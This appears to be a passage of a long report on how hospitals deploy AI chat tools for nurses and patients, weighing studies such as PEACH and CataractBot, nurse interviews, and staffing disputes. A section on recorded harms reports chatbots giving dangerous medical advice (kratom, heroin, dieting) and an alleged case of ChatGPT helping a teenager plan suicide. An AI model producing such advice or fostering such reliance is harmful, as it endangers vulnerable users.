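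Mayo Clinic has given its Nurse Virtual Assistant, a software tool, to more than 9,600 nurses on wards and in emergency departments. One tab of the patient record shows a summary written for nurses, with links to nursing references, instructions for giving drugs by drip, and hospital policies. An emergency nurse in Arizona said he valued having earlier hospital stays, clinic visits and phone calls summarised moments after a patient arrived. Nurses can use the policy links to check what to do, but they need the original note to check a statement about the patient.

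Mayo tested the assistant in a study before expanding it, but its announcement gives no figures for accuracy, time saved or use. The 9,600 figure counts all nurses who have the tool, including any who never use it.

*Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Oracle's AI agent, which doctors had already had for about two years, became available to American nurses in September 2026. Nurses can use it to search a record by voice and generate nursing summaries. Voice search is useful when a nurse's hands are busy, but she may not want to ask aloud about a patient's HIV test in a shared room.

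Ambience Healthcare added two tools to its existing Chart Chat for Nursing in June 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*, describes one that summarizes the patient's entire record and another that helps fill in flowsheets, the grids where nurses enter vital signs and bedside assessments. The company says a three-tier safety design prevents made-up content. Using AI both to write the record and to answer questions from it creates a risk. If the flowsheet tool enters a wrong blood pressure and the nurse doesn't notice, the chat tool can later report that number accurately from the record, and its link to the source entry will appear to confirm it.

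### PEACH, a silent deployment in Singapore

A hospital can test a staff chatbot before relying on it through a silent deployment, in which staff run the tool on real cases in a working clinic but keep its answers from affecting care. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a silent deployment at Singapore General Hospital, in a clinic that sees about 120 patients a day before surgery.

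PEACH ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024. The hospital's 35 guidelines for preparing patients filled more than 400 pages. The researchers condensed them to about 35,600 words and gave PEACH the whole text with every question, so it didn't need to search them. Staff found the relevant parts of the patient's record themselves and copied them into the chat on a secure hospital laptop.

Five nurses and five junior doctors took part. They made each decision as usual, asking a senior doctor if necessary, and only then put the question to PEACH. Anaesthetists later graded the answers against the hospital's guidelines, or against international guidelines or expert opinion if the hospital's did not cover the question. PEACH answered 78 of the 80 questions correctly (97.5%). The researchers then submitted all 80 questions twice more, because an LLM can answer the same question differently.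 Over the three rounds, 232 of 240 answers were correct (96.7%), and PEACH got 75 of the 80 questions right every time.

PEACH got one question wrong in all three rounds. It advised stopping empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of the correct three. Taking the drug too close to an operation can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The hospital's guideline gave the three-day rule for this family of drugs but named only dapagliflozin as an example. After the researchers added empagliflozin by name, PEACH answered correctly all three times, which raised its total to 235 correct answers out of 240 (97.9%).

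This was a useful discovery, since a tired junior doctor could have misread the guideline too. But the improved score is partly circular, because the researchers fixed the guideline after seeing the error and then tested PEACH on the same question. Ke and colleagues also report that 97.9% is significantly better than their target of 95% (*p* = 0.018). They calculated this as if the 240 answers were independent, but there were only 80 questions, each answered three times. With one answer per question, even 79 correct out of 80 would give a *p* value of about 0.09.

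The claim that PEACH would help staff decide better or faster in 95% of cases rests only on the ratings of two junior doctors, one of whom had not taken part in the deployment. Each doctor rated the 80 cases. PEACH produced answers in 10 to 15 seconds, but the study did not measure how long staff took to decide with and without it.

A silent deployment protects patients from a tool's early errors, but it can't reveal automation bias, because the nurses had already decided when they saw PEACH's answer. If a nurse had asked PEACH about empagliflozin before deciding, she might have noticed the mistake, or she might have followed it and told the patient to stop the drug a day before surgery.

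### A chatbot with doctors checking its answers

At Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, experts checked a chatbot's answers to patients during ordinary use. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 weeks of messages to the chatbot, CataractBot, which used GPT-4 to answer questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp. Staff signed up 550 patients and attendants (usually relatives), and 318 of them sent a total of 1,992 messages.

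CataractBot replied in about nine seconds, using information approved by the hospital, and labelled the reply as unverified. It sent medical questions and its answers to the patient's doctor, and practical ones to a patient coordinator. The doctor or coordinator marked whether each answer was accurate and complete. If an answer needed correcting, they typed a few words and the bot worked them into a new reply. A senior surgeon decided which corrections to add to the bot's store of information.

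Experts accepted 84.5% of the medical answers and 69.5% of the practical ones. Many of the rejected answers said "I don't know", often because the bot had no access to the patient's details. The bot rarely invented content, but one of the five cases could have caused trouble. In that case, a patient wrote only "Reports?", and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports.

Verification took an average of 160 minutes, mostly waiting time while the doctors saw patients and operated. Once an expert had rejected an answer, the correction arrived after about 1.6 minutes on average, so the 301 corrections would have taken around eight hours. Sachdeva and colleagues don't report how long experts spent reading. If each of the roughly 1,800 answers took half a minute to read, that would add 15 hours, for a total of about an hour a week shared among seven people. This excludes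 the senior surgeon's review of 290 answers for the bot's store.

Having experts check answers after patients receive them takes few resources, but the delay weakens the protection. A patient who asks whether she can wash her hair gets an answer in nine seconds and may wash it long before a doctor corrects the answer, so the "unverified" label helps only if she waits. Holding back each answer until an expert approved it would be safer, but a patient who needed reassurance at night might then hear nothing until morning. Duke's phone agent can't use either method, because callers expect a reply within a second. For written replies, Tim Burdick, a family doctor who helped lead the study of AI drafts at Dartmouth, told Dartmouth that he doesn't foresee replies going to patients through a portal without a clinician editing them first.

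The experts left 25% of the practical questions unverified, compared with about 1% of the medical ones. Most of these unverified practical questions came on the day before surgery, when patients wanted to know what time to arrive. The bot had no access to the schedule, so some patients asked again or tapped through the suggested questions. Coordinators also had little incentive to answer, because one patient's appointment time couldn't improve the bot's replies to anyone else. Connecting the bot to the schedule would probably have helped these patients more than a better LLM.

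A verified answer could also depend on which doctor checked it. One doctor approved the advice to wait ten days before washing the hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the bot's store, and the bot began to answer "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days".

### Weaknesses of before-and-after records

Experts at Sankara accepted 65.6% of CataractBot's answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing store of corrections, which is plausible because the bot also answered "I don't know" less often. But later patients may have asked easier questions, and experts may have become less strict after approving hundreds of answers. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving the first month's questions to both the first and last versions of the bot, then asking doctors to grade the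 answers without knowing which version produced them.

Some changes are so large and direct that they hardly need a comparison group. Duke's share of calls going straight to nurses would not have fallen from 75% to 26% by itself. Effects on patients are harder to attribute to a chatbot because many other things influence them. If a hospital installed a phone agent after a bad winter, when its nurses were overwhelmed and patients waited too long, waiting times would probably improve by summer anyway. On a before-and-after chart, that improvement would look like the agent's effect. A new drug with fewer side effects, or three extra nurses, could also produce an improvement that looked the same.

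The hospitals in these records also chose to take part. Early buyers tend to have keen managers and enough technical staff to fix problems, and a few, like WellSpan, own a share of the seller. Hippocratic AI has six health systems as investors. Hospitals that tried an agent and stopped using it have little reason to announce this, so the published records probably overstate how well an agent will work at the next hospital.

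Sellers and buyers also choose which results to publish. Hours saved and calls diverted are easy to count and help justify the purchase, but missed infections are harder to find and embarrass both sides. Sankara's records are more informative than most because Sachdeva and colleagues also reported that some questions were ignored, some advice conflicted and 232 people signed up but never sent a message.

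Duke could get much better evidence from its expansion to eight sites, at little extra cost, by introducing Sage at the remaining sites in random order. The sites still waiting would serve as a comparison group for those that already had it. Before starting, Duke could also commit to publishing how long callers with a fever waited to speak to a nurse and how many diverted callers needed emergency care, and have someone outside Duke and Ellipsis Health do the counting.

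## Interviews and focus groups on how chat tools change care work

A hospital's record of hours saved rarely includes the new tasks a chatbot creates, such as reading its conversations or explaining its answers. Researchers learn about those tasks mostly through interviews and focus groups with staff.

These studies often include fewer than 20 people. If a problem affects a share *p* of all nurses, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen nurses has met it is:

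1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a problem affects one nurse in ten, researchers who interview 16 nurses have an 81% chance of hearing about it. Interviews are therefore good for discovering problems but poor for finding out whether a problem affects 10% of nurses or 40%. The samples also aren't random, because researchers look for people with relevant experience. For example, in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses who already knew about LLMs or had used them, so nurses who avoid the technology had little chance to explain why.

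### Haematology nurses who review a chatbot's conversations

For *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a blood-disease hospital in Tianjin, China, who had worked with a chatbot for six months in a randomised trial. The nurses introduced the chatbot to patients, who asked it about their illness and treatment. Afterwards the nurses read each conversation, corrected mistakes and filled gaps. The chatbot came from the research behind the Wuhan reception-desk trial. It ran on chinese-alpaca-2-7b, a small model from 2023, so a current model would probably need less correction.

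Tang and colleagues organise the interviews around three tensions, the first between efficiency and safe information. These nurses spent a median of 2.3 hours a day on health education. One used to repeat the same content at least three times a day, and another said patients no longer kept stopping them to ask the same questions. But the nurses now had to read chatbot conversations and revise answers. One pointed out that if they forgot to check, a patient could be left with wrong information because "we won't correct it in time". Even when they did check, the patient had already read the answer, as at Sankara Eye Hospital.

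The second tension concerns the nurses' role. They did less explaining and more judging of explanations, and judging takes more knowledge. A nurse with two years' experience said, "I have to judge whether the model's responses are correct." Patients who had used the chatbot also came back with more questions, some unexpected, and the same nurse could hardly keep up. New nurses may learn the material well enough to spot errors by repeating basic explanations, though this is dull for experienced nurses.

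The third is between the benefit to patients and their difficulty in using the chatbot. Well-educated patients who knew what they wanted to ask seemed to gain most. Some newly admitted patients did not know what to ask, and many older ones did not understand the name of their disease. One man was reluctant to try because he couldn't type and didn't read well. The nurses also found the answers too academic for some patients, and thought that severely ill people should not use the chatbot alone. The chatbot may therefore save the most time with patients who already needed little teaching.

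Tang and colleagues say they found the opposite of what people worried about overreliance would expect, because the nurses took their responsibility for checking so seriously. Interviews can't establish that the nurses avoided overreliance, and nobody tested whether they caught the chatbot's errors. The doctors in Biro's planted-error simulation also thought well of the AI drafts whose mistakes they missed. The interviewer had helped to coordinate the trial, which may have made criticism awkward. But all the eligible nurses took part, so the sample was not limited to enthusiasts. They received paid leave and salary support, but learned of this only after the interviews.

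### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

The study did not time any of this work, so the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a nurse normally spends 20 minutes teaching each of six patients during a shift. If five of them can use a chatbot, her teaching time drops to eight minutes for each of those five, but the sixth, who can't use it, still needs the full 20 minutes.

| Task | Minutes saved | Minutes spent |
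|---|---|---|
| Less teaching for five patients | 60 | |
| Introducing the chatbot, 2 minutes each | | 10 |
| Reading five conversations, 5 minutes each | | 25 |
| Correcting answers with two patients, 6 minutes each | | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 47 |

The nurse gains 13 minutes. If she instead skims each conversation in one minute and misses both errors, she spends only 15 minutes on the chatbot and gains 45. A manager who looks only at time saved would conclude that the tool works more than three times as well when she misses the errors.

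Mount Sinai hospital in New York uses an AI nurse agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the head of the unit says Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. But Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, told a New York City Council meeting that nurses must still check Sofiya's work. It is unclear from the article whether the time for those checks was subtracted from the 200 hours. If it wasn't, the real saving is smaller.

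A hospital can save money even when its nurses save little time. Euronews (2025) reports that Hippocratic AI first advertised its agents at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse. The company has since dropped that pitch and now emphasises its testing. At those prices, an hour of an agent's work and half an hour for a nurse to check it would cost about $29, or $11 less than an hour of the nurse's work. A finance director could call this a success, while the nurse sees an hour of talking to patients replaced by half an hour of reading transcripts and half an hour of other work.

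### Responsibility for an answer someone else wrote

All 16 nurses in Tianjin said that they remained accountable for the quality of patient education. One with more than ten years' experience said that "quality issues ultimately fall back on nurses" because nurses still make the decisions. In this arrangement, however, the nurse did not decide what the patient would read and saw the text only afterwards, though she was still accountable for it.

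A nurse may also need to disobey a tool's instructions to protect her patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American that he was helping in the emergency department when an AI alert for sepsis appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The nurse in charge told him to start fluids by drip, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not discuss the case. The alert did not come from a chatbot, but a nurse could face the same argument over a chatbot's advice if her hospital treats that advice as the default.

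Advisory Board (2024) describes a survey in which 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of patients' outcomes or needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. In the same survey, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about current chatbots.

The American Nurses Association, a professional body, wants nurses to have the final authority in care decisions and considers "black box" systems incompatible with professional accountability, according to HIT Consultant. But a nurse has little real authority unless she can see what an answer is based on, can change it, and has time to do both. Otherwise, calling her the final authority mainly means that the hospital will blame her for errors. Nurses' unions have also asked for protection from discipline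 when a nurse disregards automated advice. The next section covers how the law divides liability.

### Interruptions

Chat tools interrupt staff to pass on a call, flag a worrying answer or ask for approval. Research on these interruptions is scarce, but nurses have long experience with alerts from other monitoring software. Speaking to Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy required staff to assess every alert, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

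In the illustrative shift, four extra three-minute interruptions would use up 12 of the 13 minutes saved. Their timing also matters, because a nurse who stops halfway through preparing a drug may lose her place. Six tools that each send three alerts in a 12-hour shift would produce 18 alerts, or one every 40 minutes. A company that tests its own tool can easily overlook this burden, because three alerts seem harmless.

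Vague alerts are less useful because the nurse has to work out what prompted them. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton that reported changes in vital signs without specifics, according to Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative. She said nurses usually noticed the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. A chatbot could do better by quoting the patient's own words. A nurse would learn far more from "Patient reports shivering since 2 a.m., eleven days after chemotherapy" than from "possible deterioration".

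### AI Now's study of American nursing

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a long report on these problems, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). It opens with a night shift worked by a nurse called Susan. She has asked for the night off but can't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. She corrects AI-written summaries, and an elderly patient throws a shoe at the screen where an "AI nurse" is supposed to explain his discharge. The software can't process his accent, and he wants to talk to a human.

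Wells and Park explain directly after the story that Susan is fictional and that they combined the experiences of real nurses to create her. Her story clearly illustrates how several tools can get in the way of one nurse's work, but no one can check it as a real case. It also can't show that any real nurse had all these problems in one night, or that patients often react to AI nurses this way.

The report draws on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the study, reports that all of them belonged to National Nurses United, a large American nurses' union. Unless some nurses attended more than once, the focus groups averaged only two people each, which allows for detail but not much debate. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these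 experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

Nurses' most concrete complaints were about Timpani, a scheduling tool that they said had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, uses it in more than 130 of its hospitals, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). HCA replied that nobody should judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members, and that it had saved nursing managers a lot of time.

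Accounts from 16 nurses can't show how well Timpani works on average, as HCA says, but if the accounts are accurate, even one bad schedule reveals a fault worth fixing. HCA and the nurses may also be describing different people's time, since a manager saves hours by no longer building a schedule by hand, while nurses who receive a bad one have to find someone who can change it.

Wells and Park's study is more useful for understanding how hospitals introduce AI than for judging chatbots. Two of the three cases it examines in depth, Timpani and the patient-monitoring device Oxevision, are not chatbots. The third, AI charting in the patient record, is closer because nurses have to correct text that software has written.

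Wells and Park also make a political argument. They describe the spread of AI in healthcare as "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert", and say people should judge these tools by who gains power from them as well as by whether they work. Readers can accept the nurses' accounts without accepting this argument, which depends on views about employers and technology companies that focus groups can't test. HCA has a product to defend, and AI Now Institute also has a cause to advance, since its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls its health research "action-oriented".

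### The dispute over a nursing shortage

Employers and vendors usually justify AI by pointing to a shortage of nurses. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* says that healthcare organisations have turned to AI because of persistent staff shortages, sicker patients and more paperwork. On this view, a chatbot that answers routine questions gives nurses more time for care that needs a person. But McKinsey's survey of more than 500 American nurses found that AI had so far mostly been added to existing work and had left the basics of care largely unchanged.

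Wells and Park deny that there is a shortage of nurses and blame hospitals that cut costs by employing too few. National Nurses United has long argued the same. In a statement to the US Senate, the union's Castillo cited a 2017 government report that found enough registered nurses in all but a handful of states, and said that hospitals had driven nurses away from bedside care by understaffing.

The figures on both sides are weak. The 2017 report predates the pandemic, when many nurses gave up hands-on care, according to Castillo's own statement. Wells and Park point out that healthcare leads American job growth, but fast hiring doesn't show that hospitals have enough nurses. *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* (Gorbenko, 2026), a study of virtual nurses at Mount Sinai, cites projections of a US shortage of 1.8 to 3 million nurses, which is hard to believe in a country with a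 little over three million working registered nurses.

Both sides could agree that a ward has too few nurses, but the cause affects what happens to any time a chatbot saves. A hospital that can't find enough nurses will probably give that time to patients, while one that is trying to spend less on nurses may cut posts instead. In July 2026 the New York State Nurses Association said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of an AI-powered tool, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). This is the union's explanation, not an independent finding. Hospitals could help settle the argument by publishing the number of patients per nurse before and after they introduce a chatbot.

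### Which nurses get a say

National Nurses United has opposed hospital AI more forcefully than most American unions have opposed AI in their own industries. It still doesn't rule out that AI could help its members, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. It mainly objects that employers introduce tools without nurses' agreement and that the tools weaken clinical judgement.

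The American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association, is more optimistic about the technology but shares some of these concerns. Its chief nursing officer, Brad Goettl, sees promise in software that spots sepsis from small changes over several hours. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he says that developers often treat doctors as the clinical experts and forget nurses, and that a tool built this way can add to nurses' work. He wants a hospital that redesigns emergency triage to involve a nurse who specialises in information systems and knows how an alert travels through the patient record, as well as a triage nurse who knows what it is like to receive one while assessing a patient.

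Employers say they already involve nurses in developing AI tools. KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* introduces an HCA executive by saying that the company's AI development involves doctors and nurses from the beginning. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* says that a registered nurse at HCA led the development of Nurse Handoff, a tool that writes shift reports. But helping to improve a tool doesn't necessarily give nurses the power to reject it, and the unions want more of that power.

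Consulting nurses also takes up their time. At Mount Sinai, leaders told Gorbenko that they took nurses off the ward to discuss projects, but the nurses often couldn't stay for the whole hour. A hospital that wants their advice has to pay someone to look after their patients meanwhile.

### What virtual nurses suggest about chatbots

Virtual nurses are human, but they can be compared with chat tools because both take over conversations at admission and discharge. In Muir and colleagues' survey of 880 bedside nurses, 57% said virtual nurses did not reduce their workload. Few of the others reported a large reduction (HealthDay, 2025). The nurses were more positive about quality, and 53% said virtual nurses had improved care, though only 11% said by a lot. Their complaints included patients' distrust and inefficient ways of working.

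Gorbenko's interviews at Mount Sinai suggest how working with virtual nurses can take up time. Bedside nurses had to leave the patient record and open a separate system to request a virtual nurse. Virtual nurses couldn't print discharge papers on the ward, so a bedside nurse had to find and print them. One nurse said that an admission through an interpreter could take over an hour with a virtual nurse, compared with about half an hour in person, so she would probably do it herself. When a taxi was about to leave, bedside nurses completed the discharge without the virtual nurse.

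A chatbot would have the same problems, since it can't collect papers from a printer or wheel a patient to a taxi. It might even save less time than a virtual nurse, because a bedside nurse can normally trust a qualified colleague's work but may have to check the chatbot's.

A hospital can run many chatbots at once, so patients need not wait for one to become free. Chatbots may also avoid delays with interpreters. The Star's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes Ana, an AI agent available at any hour in languages from Hindi to Haitian Creole. This is an advantage only if Ana's medical advice is as reliable in Haitian Creole as in English. The 57% figure is therefore a reason to doubt promises of saved time, but it doesn't predict how chatbots will perform.

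Attitudes can also improve with use. Staff at Mount Sinai were wary at first, but later told Gorbenko that the virtual nurses reduced paperwork and overtime. Only 16 of the 33 people invited took part, and some were managers or worked for the company that supplied the service, so their accounts may be too favourable. The survey covered many more hospitals, but some of those hospitals may not have had time to fix problems like those Mount Sinai found. Both studies used data from 2024.

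### Conversations that staff no longer have

A nurse explaining a medicine may also notice that the patient is confused or short of breath. One of the Tianjin nurses worried about losing chances to notice such things, saying that some problems come to light only in direct contact with patients. Another had learned new things from the chatbot, because patients asked it questions they would never ask a nurse, such as how likely they were to survive. A nurse who reads such a question can talk to the patient about it. But patients should know that nurses read these chats, and some may then stop asking.

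Conversations between colleagues can disappear too. In ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*, a nurse named Breslin describes how automated reports replaced his talks with emergency nurses about patients moving to his unit. He once entered a room without a mask because nobody had told him that the patient had COVID. A chatbot that answers questions about the record could have given him the test result if he had thought to ask, but not anything the emergency nurse had noticed but hadn't written down. Nurse Handoff, which HCA is piloting in five hospitals, lets nurses add their own notes to the automated report, which helps if they have time to write them.

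Nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines fear that AI monitoring is making their calls less humane. In *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers questioned calls longer than 15 minutes and that Kaiser had used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice. One wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that her cancer was terminal, but held back for fear of a reprimand. Kaiser denied using average call time to assess staff and said that people review the results of its monitoring tools.

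A phone chatbot would make a target for average call length harder to meet. Suppose seven of every ten calls take five minutes and the other three take 20, for an average of 9.5. If a chatbot takes over the seven short calls, the nurses' average rises to 20 minutes, although nobody is working more slowly. Managers would need to abandon the old target and accept that nurses now spend the whole shift on difficult calls.

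### Moderators of a dementia forum

Peer supporters worry less about checking an AI's facts than about whether a person wrote the words. *Exploring the Experiences of Moderators From an Asynchronous Online Dementia Support Forum* (Talbot and Coulson, 2026) reports interviews from early 2025 with five of the 11 moderators of a British charity's forum. The five had an average age of 72, and all had cared for a relative with dementia. Most had joined the forum for help and stayed to help others.

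Some moderators feared that AI-written posts would lack the authenticity and empathy that members came for. One said the forum urgently needed a policy on AI because such posts show "no personal feelings". This may be too harsh on the wording of AI replies, which readers in several experiments rated as more empathic than human ones. But these moderators valued replies based on experience, which a chatbot can't honestly claim to have. One recommended starting advice with "in my experience" so that it didn't sound like an order.

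They objected to "likes" and emoji reactions for a similar reason. They thought a member in distress should get a reply that someone had taken the trouble to write, and a thumbs-up takes almost no effort.

These are the fears of five committed volunteers and don't show that AI has damaged the forum. Members who never get a reply might feel differently, and so might people with dementia, none of whom were moderators. The moderators also described needs that software might meet. Spam had increased, some moderators spent four or five hours a day on the forum, and they wanted every new member to get a quick answer. One said that threats of suicide sometimes came when the charity's staff were off duty, leaving her with no one to ask for help. A program could flag such a post within seconds without replying to the member, but the charity would still need someone on duty to respond.

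## Recorded harms and the rules on disclosure and responsibility

In October 2025, moderators of health forums on Reddit found that the site's chatbot, Reddit Answers, was offering medical advice beside their members' posts, and they could not switch it off. The chatbot bases its replies on what people have posted on the site. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* describes a user reading the r/FamilyMedicine forum in the Reddit app who saw a suggested answer titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". It recommended kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some American states. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

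The user, a moderator, then asked the chatbot other medical questions. According to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*, it suggested heroin for chronic pain and mixed accurate and potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborn babies. By this account, only the kratom answer appeared beside a thread without the user asking for it. The fever advice may have been riskier than the heroin suggestion that made the headlines, because few people would take heroin on a chatbot's suggestion, while a tired parent might well try a home remedy on a baby who needs a doctor at once.

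The likely cause is the material the chatbot draws on. Reddit posts include jokes, sarcasm and bad advice. Readers of a thread can usually see that other members have voted a comment down or argued with it, but a summary can leave those warnings out. The kratom answer also told people to stop their current prescriptions, advice that some recovery forums forbid members to give. Moderators could delete such a comment if a member posted it, but they could not delete the answer from Reddit's own tool.

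In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beside posts. It did not tell Engadget which topics, and it gave moderators no way to turn the feature off. The announced change affects where answers appear, so it doesn't show what the chatbot now tells someone who asks it directly. Neither news report names anyone who followed the advice, and how many people saw it is unknown.

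### Tessa, a chatbot for eating disorders

Tessa, a chatbot that psychologists designed to help prevent eating disorders, is an older but much better documented case. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to KFF Health News. In March 2023, NEDA told the helpline's volunteers that it was closing the service and moving towards Tessa.

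Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can worsen the illness that Tessa was meant to prevent. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

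The version the psychologists tested could give only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that operated Tessa (no relation to the CASS chatbot on YouBaoBao), had since added a generative AI feature that composed new answers. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would never have approved it.

Whoever is right, the research on Tessa no longer described the product people were using. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* notes that randomised trials had found Tessa worked under controlled conditions, but those trials didn't test the sentences that a later version made up. Any hospital that relies on a published trial has the same problem when the seller updates the model.

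Tessa also had faults that did not come from generative AI. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity complained that it had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass said this text was part of the script, but the psychologist who had led Tessa's design denied that her team wrote it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" A scripted chatbot is limited in what it can write, but it can still give a harmful answer if it misinterprets a message.

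Developers have continued to build scripted chatbots for this group. JEM, a rule-based chatbot, received high satisfaction ratings in its first six months of public use in Australia and Canada. Those ratings come from users who answered a survey, so they are weak evidence about users it upset.

### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The most thorough official review of staff chatbots concerns the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. VA staff can enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In January 2026 the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, warned of a potential risk to patients in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Task & Purpose noted that the two-page memo gave no specific case in which the tools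 had endangered anyone.

The full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It describes a collection of 135 prompts that staff had shared among themselves, 79 of them clinical. Staff mostly used the clinical ones to draft notes and summarise patients' care. Nobody at the VA centrally checked the prompts or the text they produced. At the time, neither tool could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. Copilot Chat has since gained web search.

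The VA had already classed its AI scribe, which writes clinical notes, as "high-impact", which required testing before release and human oversight. It did not apply that class to the chat tools, although staff were using them for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. FedScoop quotes the inspectors' finding that leaders put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical".

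A search engine is a poor comparison for a chat tool. A search engine returns pages that a doctor can read and judge, while a chat tool can write a summary that a doctor pastes into the patient's record. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the next doctor may never know it was missing.

The VA has accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It promised guidance on clinical use and began work to let staff report AI-related events through its safety reporting system. The review documents missing safeguards rather than a harmful answer like those in the Reddit and Tessa cases. It is the closest of these cases to a hospital incident.

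### Documented and feared harms

These cases can be grouped into five ways a chatbot might hurt someone. Most of the groups include recorded failures but no recorded injuries.

| Route | What is documented | What remains feared or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Reddit Answers on kratom and heroin; Tessa on dieting | That someone followed the advice and became ill |
| Missed emergencies | Dangerous advice on fever in newborns; Tessa's cheerful reply to a person in distress | That a patient came to harm because help arrived late |
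| Unhealthy reliance | Deaths of people who had confided in chatbots | How far the chatbot contributed |
| Leaked health data | Private conversations in public search results | Leaks of hospital records through staff's chatbot accounts |
| Staff blamed for AI errors | Workers' accounts of pressure to follow AI | That nurses lose jobs or licences over errors they could not catch |

Tessa's dieting advice comes close to documented harm because it reached someone with a history of an eating disorder. But that person, Maxwell, was testing the chatbot and recognised the advice as dangerous. The people most at risk would not recognise the danger, and they are also the least likely to report it.

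The most serious allegations concern emotional reliance on general-purpose chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and helped him plan his death, but OpenAI denies causing it. Such cases are unusually well documented because saved conversations can show exactly what a chatbot wrote, but those records can't show what the person would have done without it. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, the case also provides little evidence of how often a hospital's follow-up agent would cause this kind of dependence.

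Legislators have acted on the fear anyway. A law signed in March 2026, summarised in Bill Sponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026), requires companies that run AI companions to tell users that the output is artificial whenever a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. This would help someone who had been deceived, but would do less for a lonely teenager who knows he is talking to software and prefers it.

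In 2025, Google's search results included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link, some of them about mental health. OpenAI then removed the setting that had allowed this. The users had chosen to share their chats, but may not have realized how widely the chats could be seen.

### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Incident reports can't establish a rate of harm, because they record only some of the harms and not the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. The VA's inspectors found no way to measure how much staff used the chat tools for clinical work. The best available sign of interest was a staff discussion site about AI, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but that figure doesn't show how many staff used AI to write patients' notes.

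Counting the harms is just as difficult. For an AI error to appear in a safety report, somebody must notice that something went wrong, recognise that AI played a part, and decide to report it. If *N* is the number of uses and *h* the share that cause harm, then:

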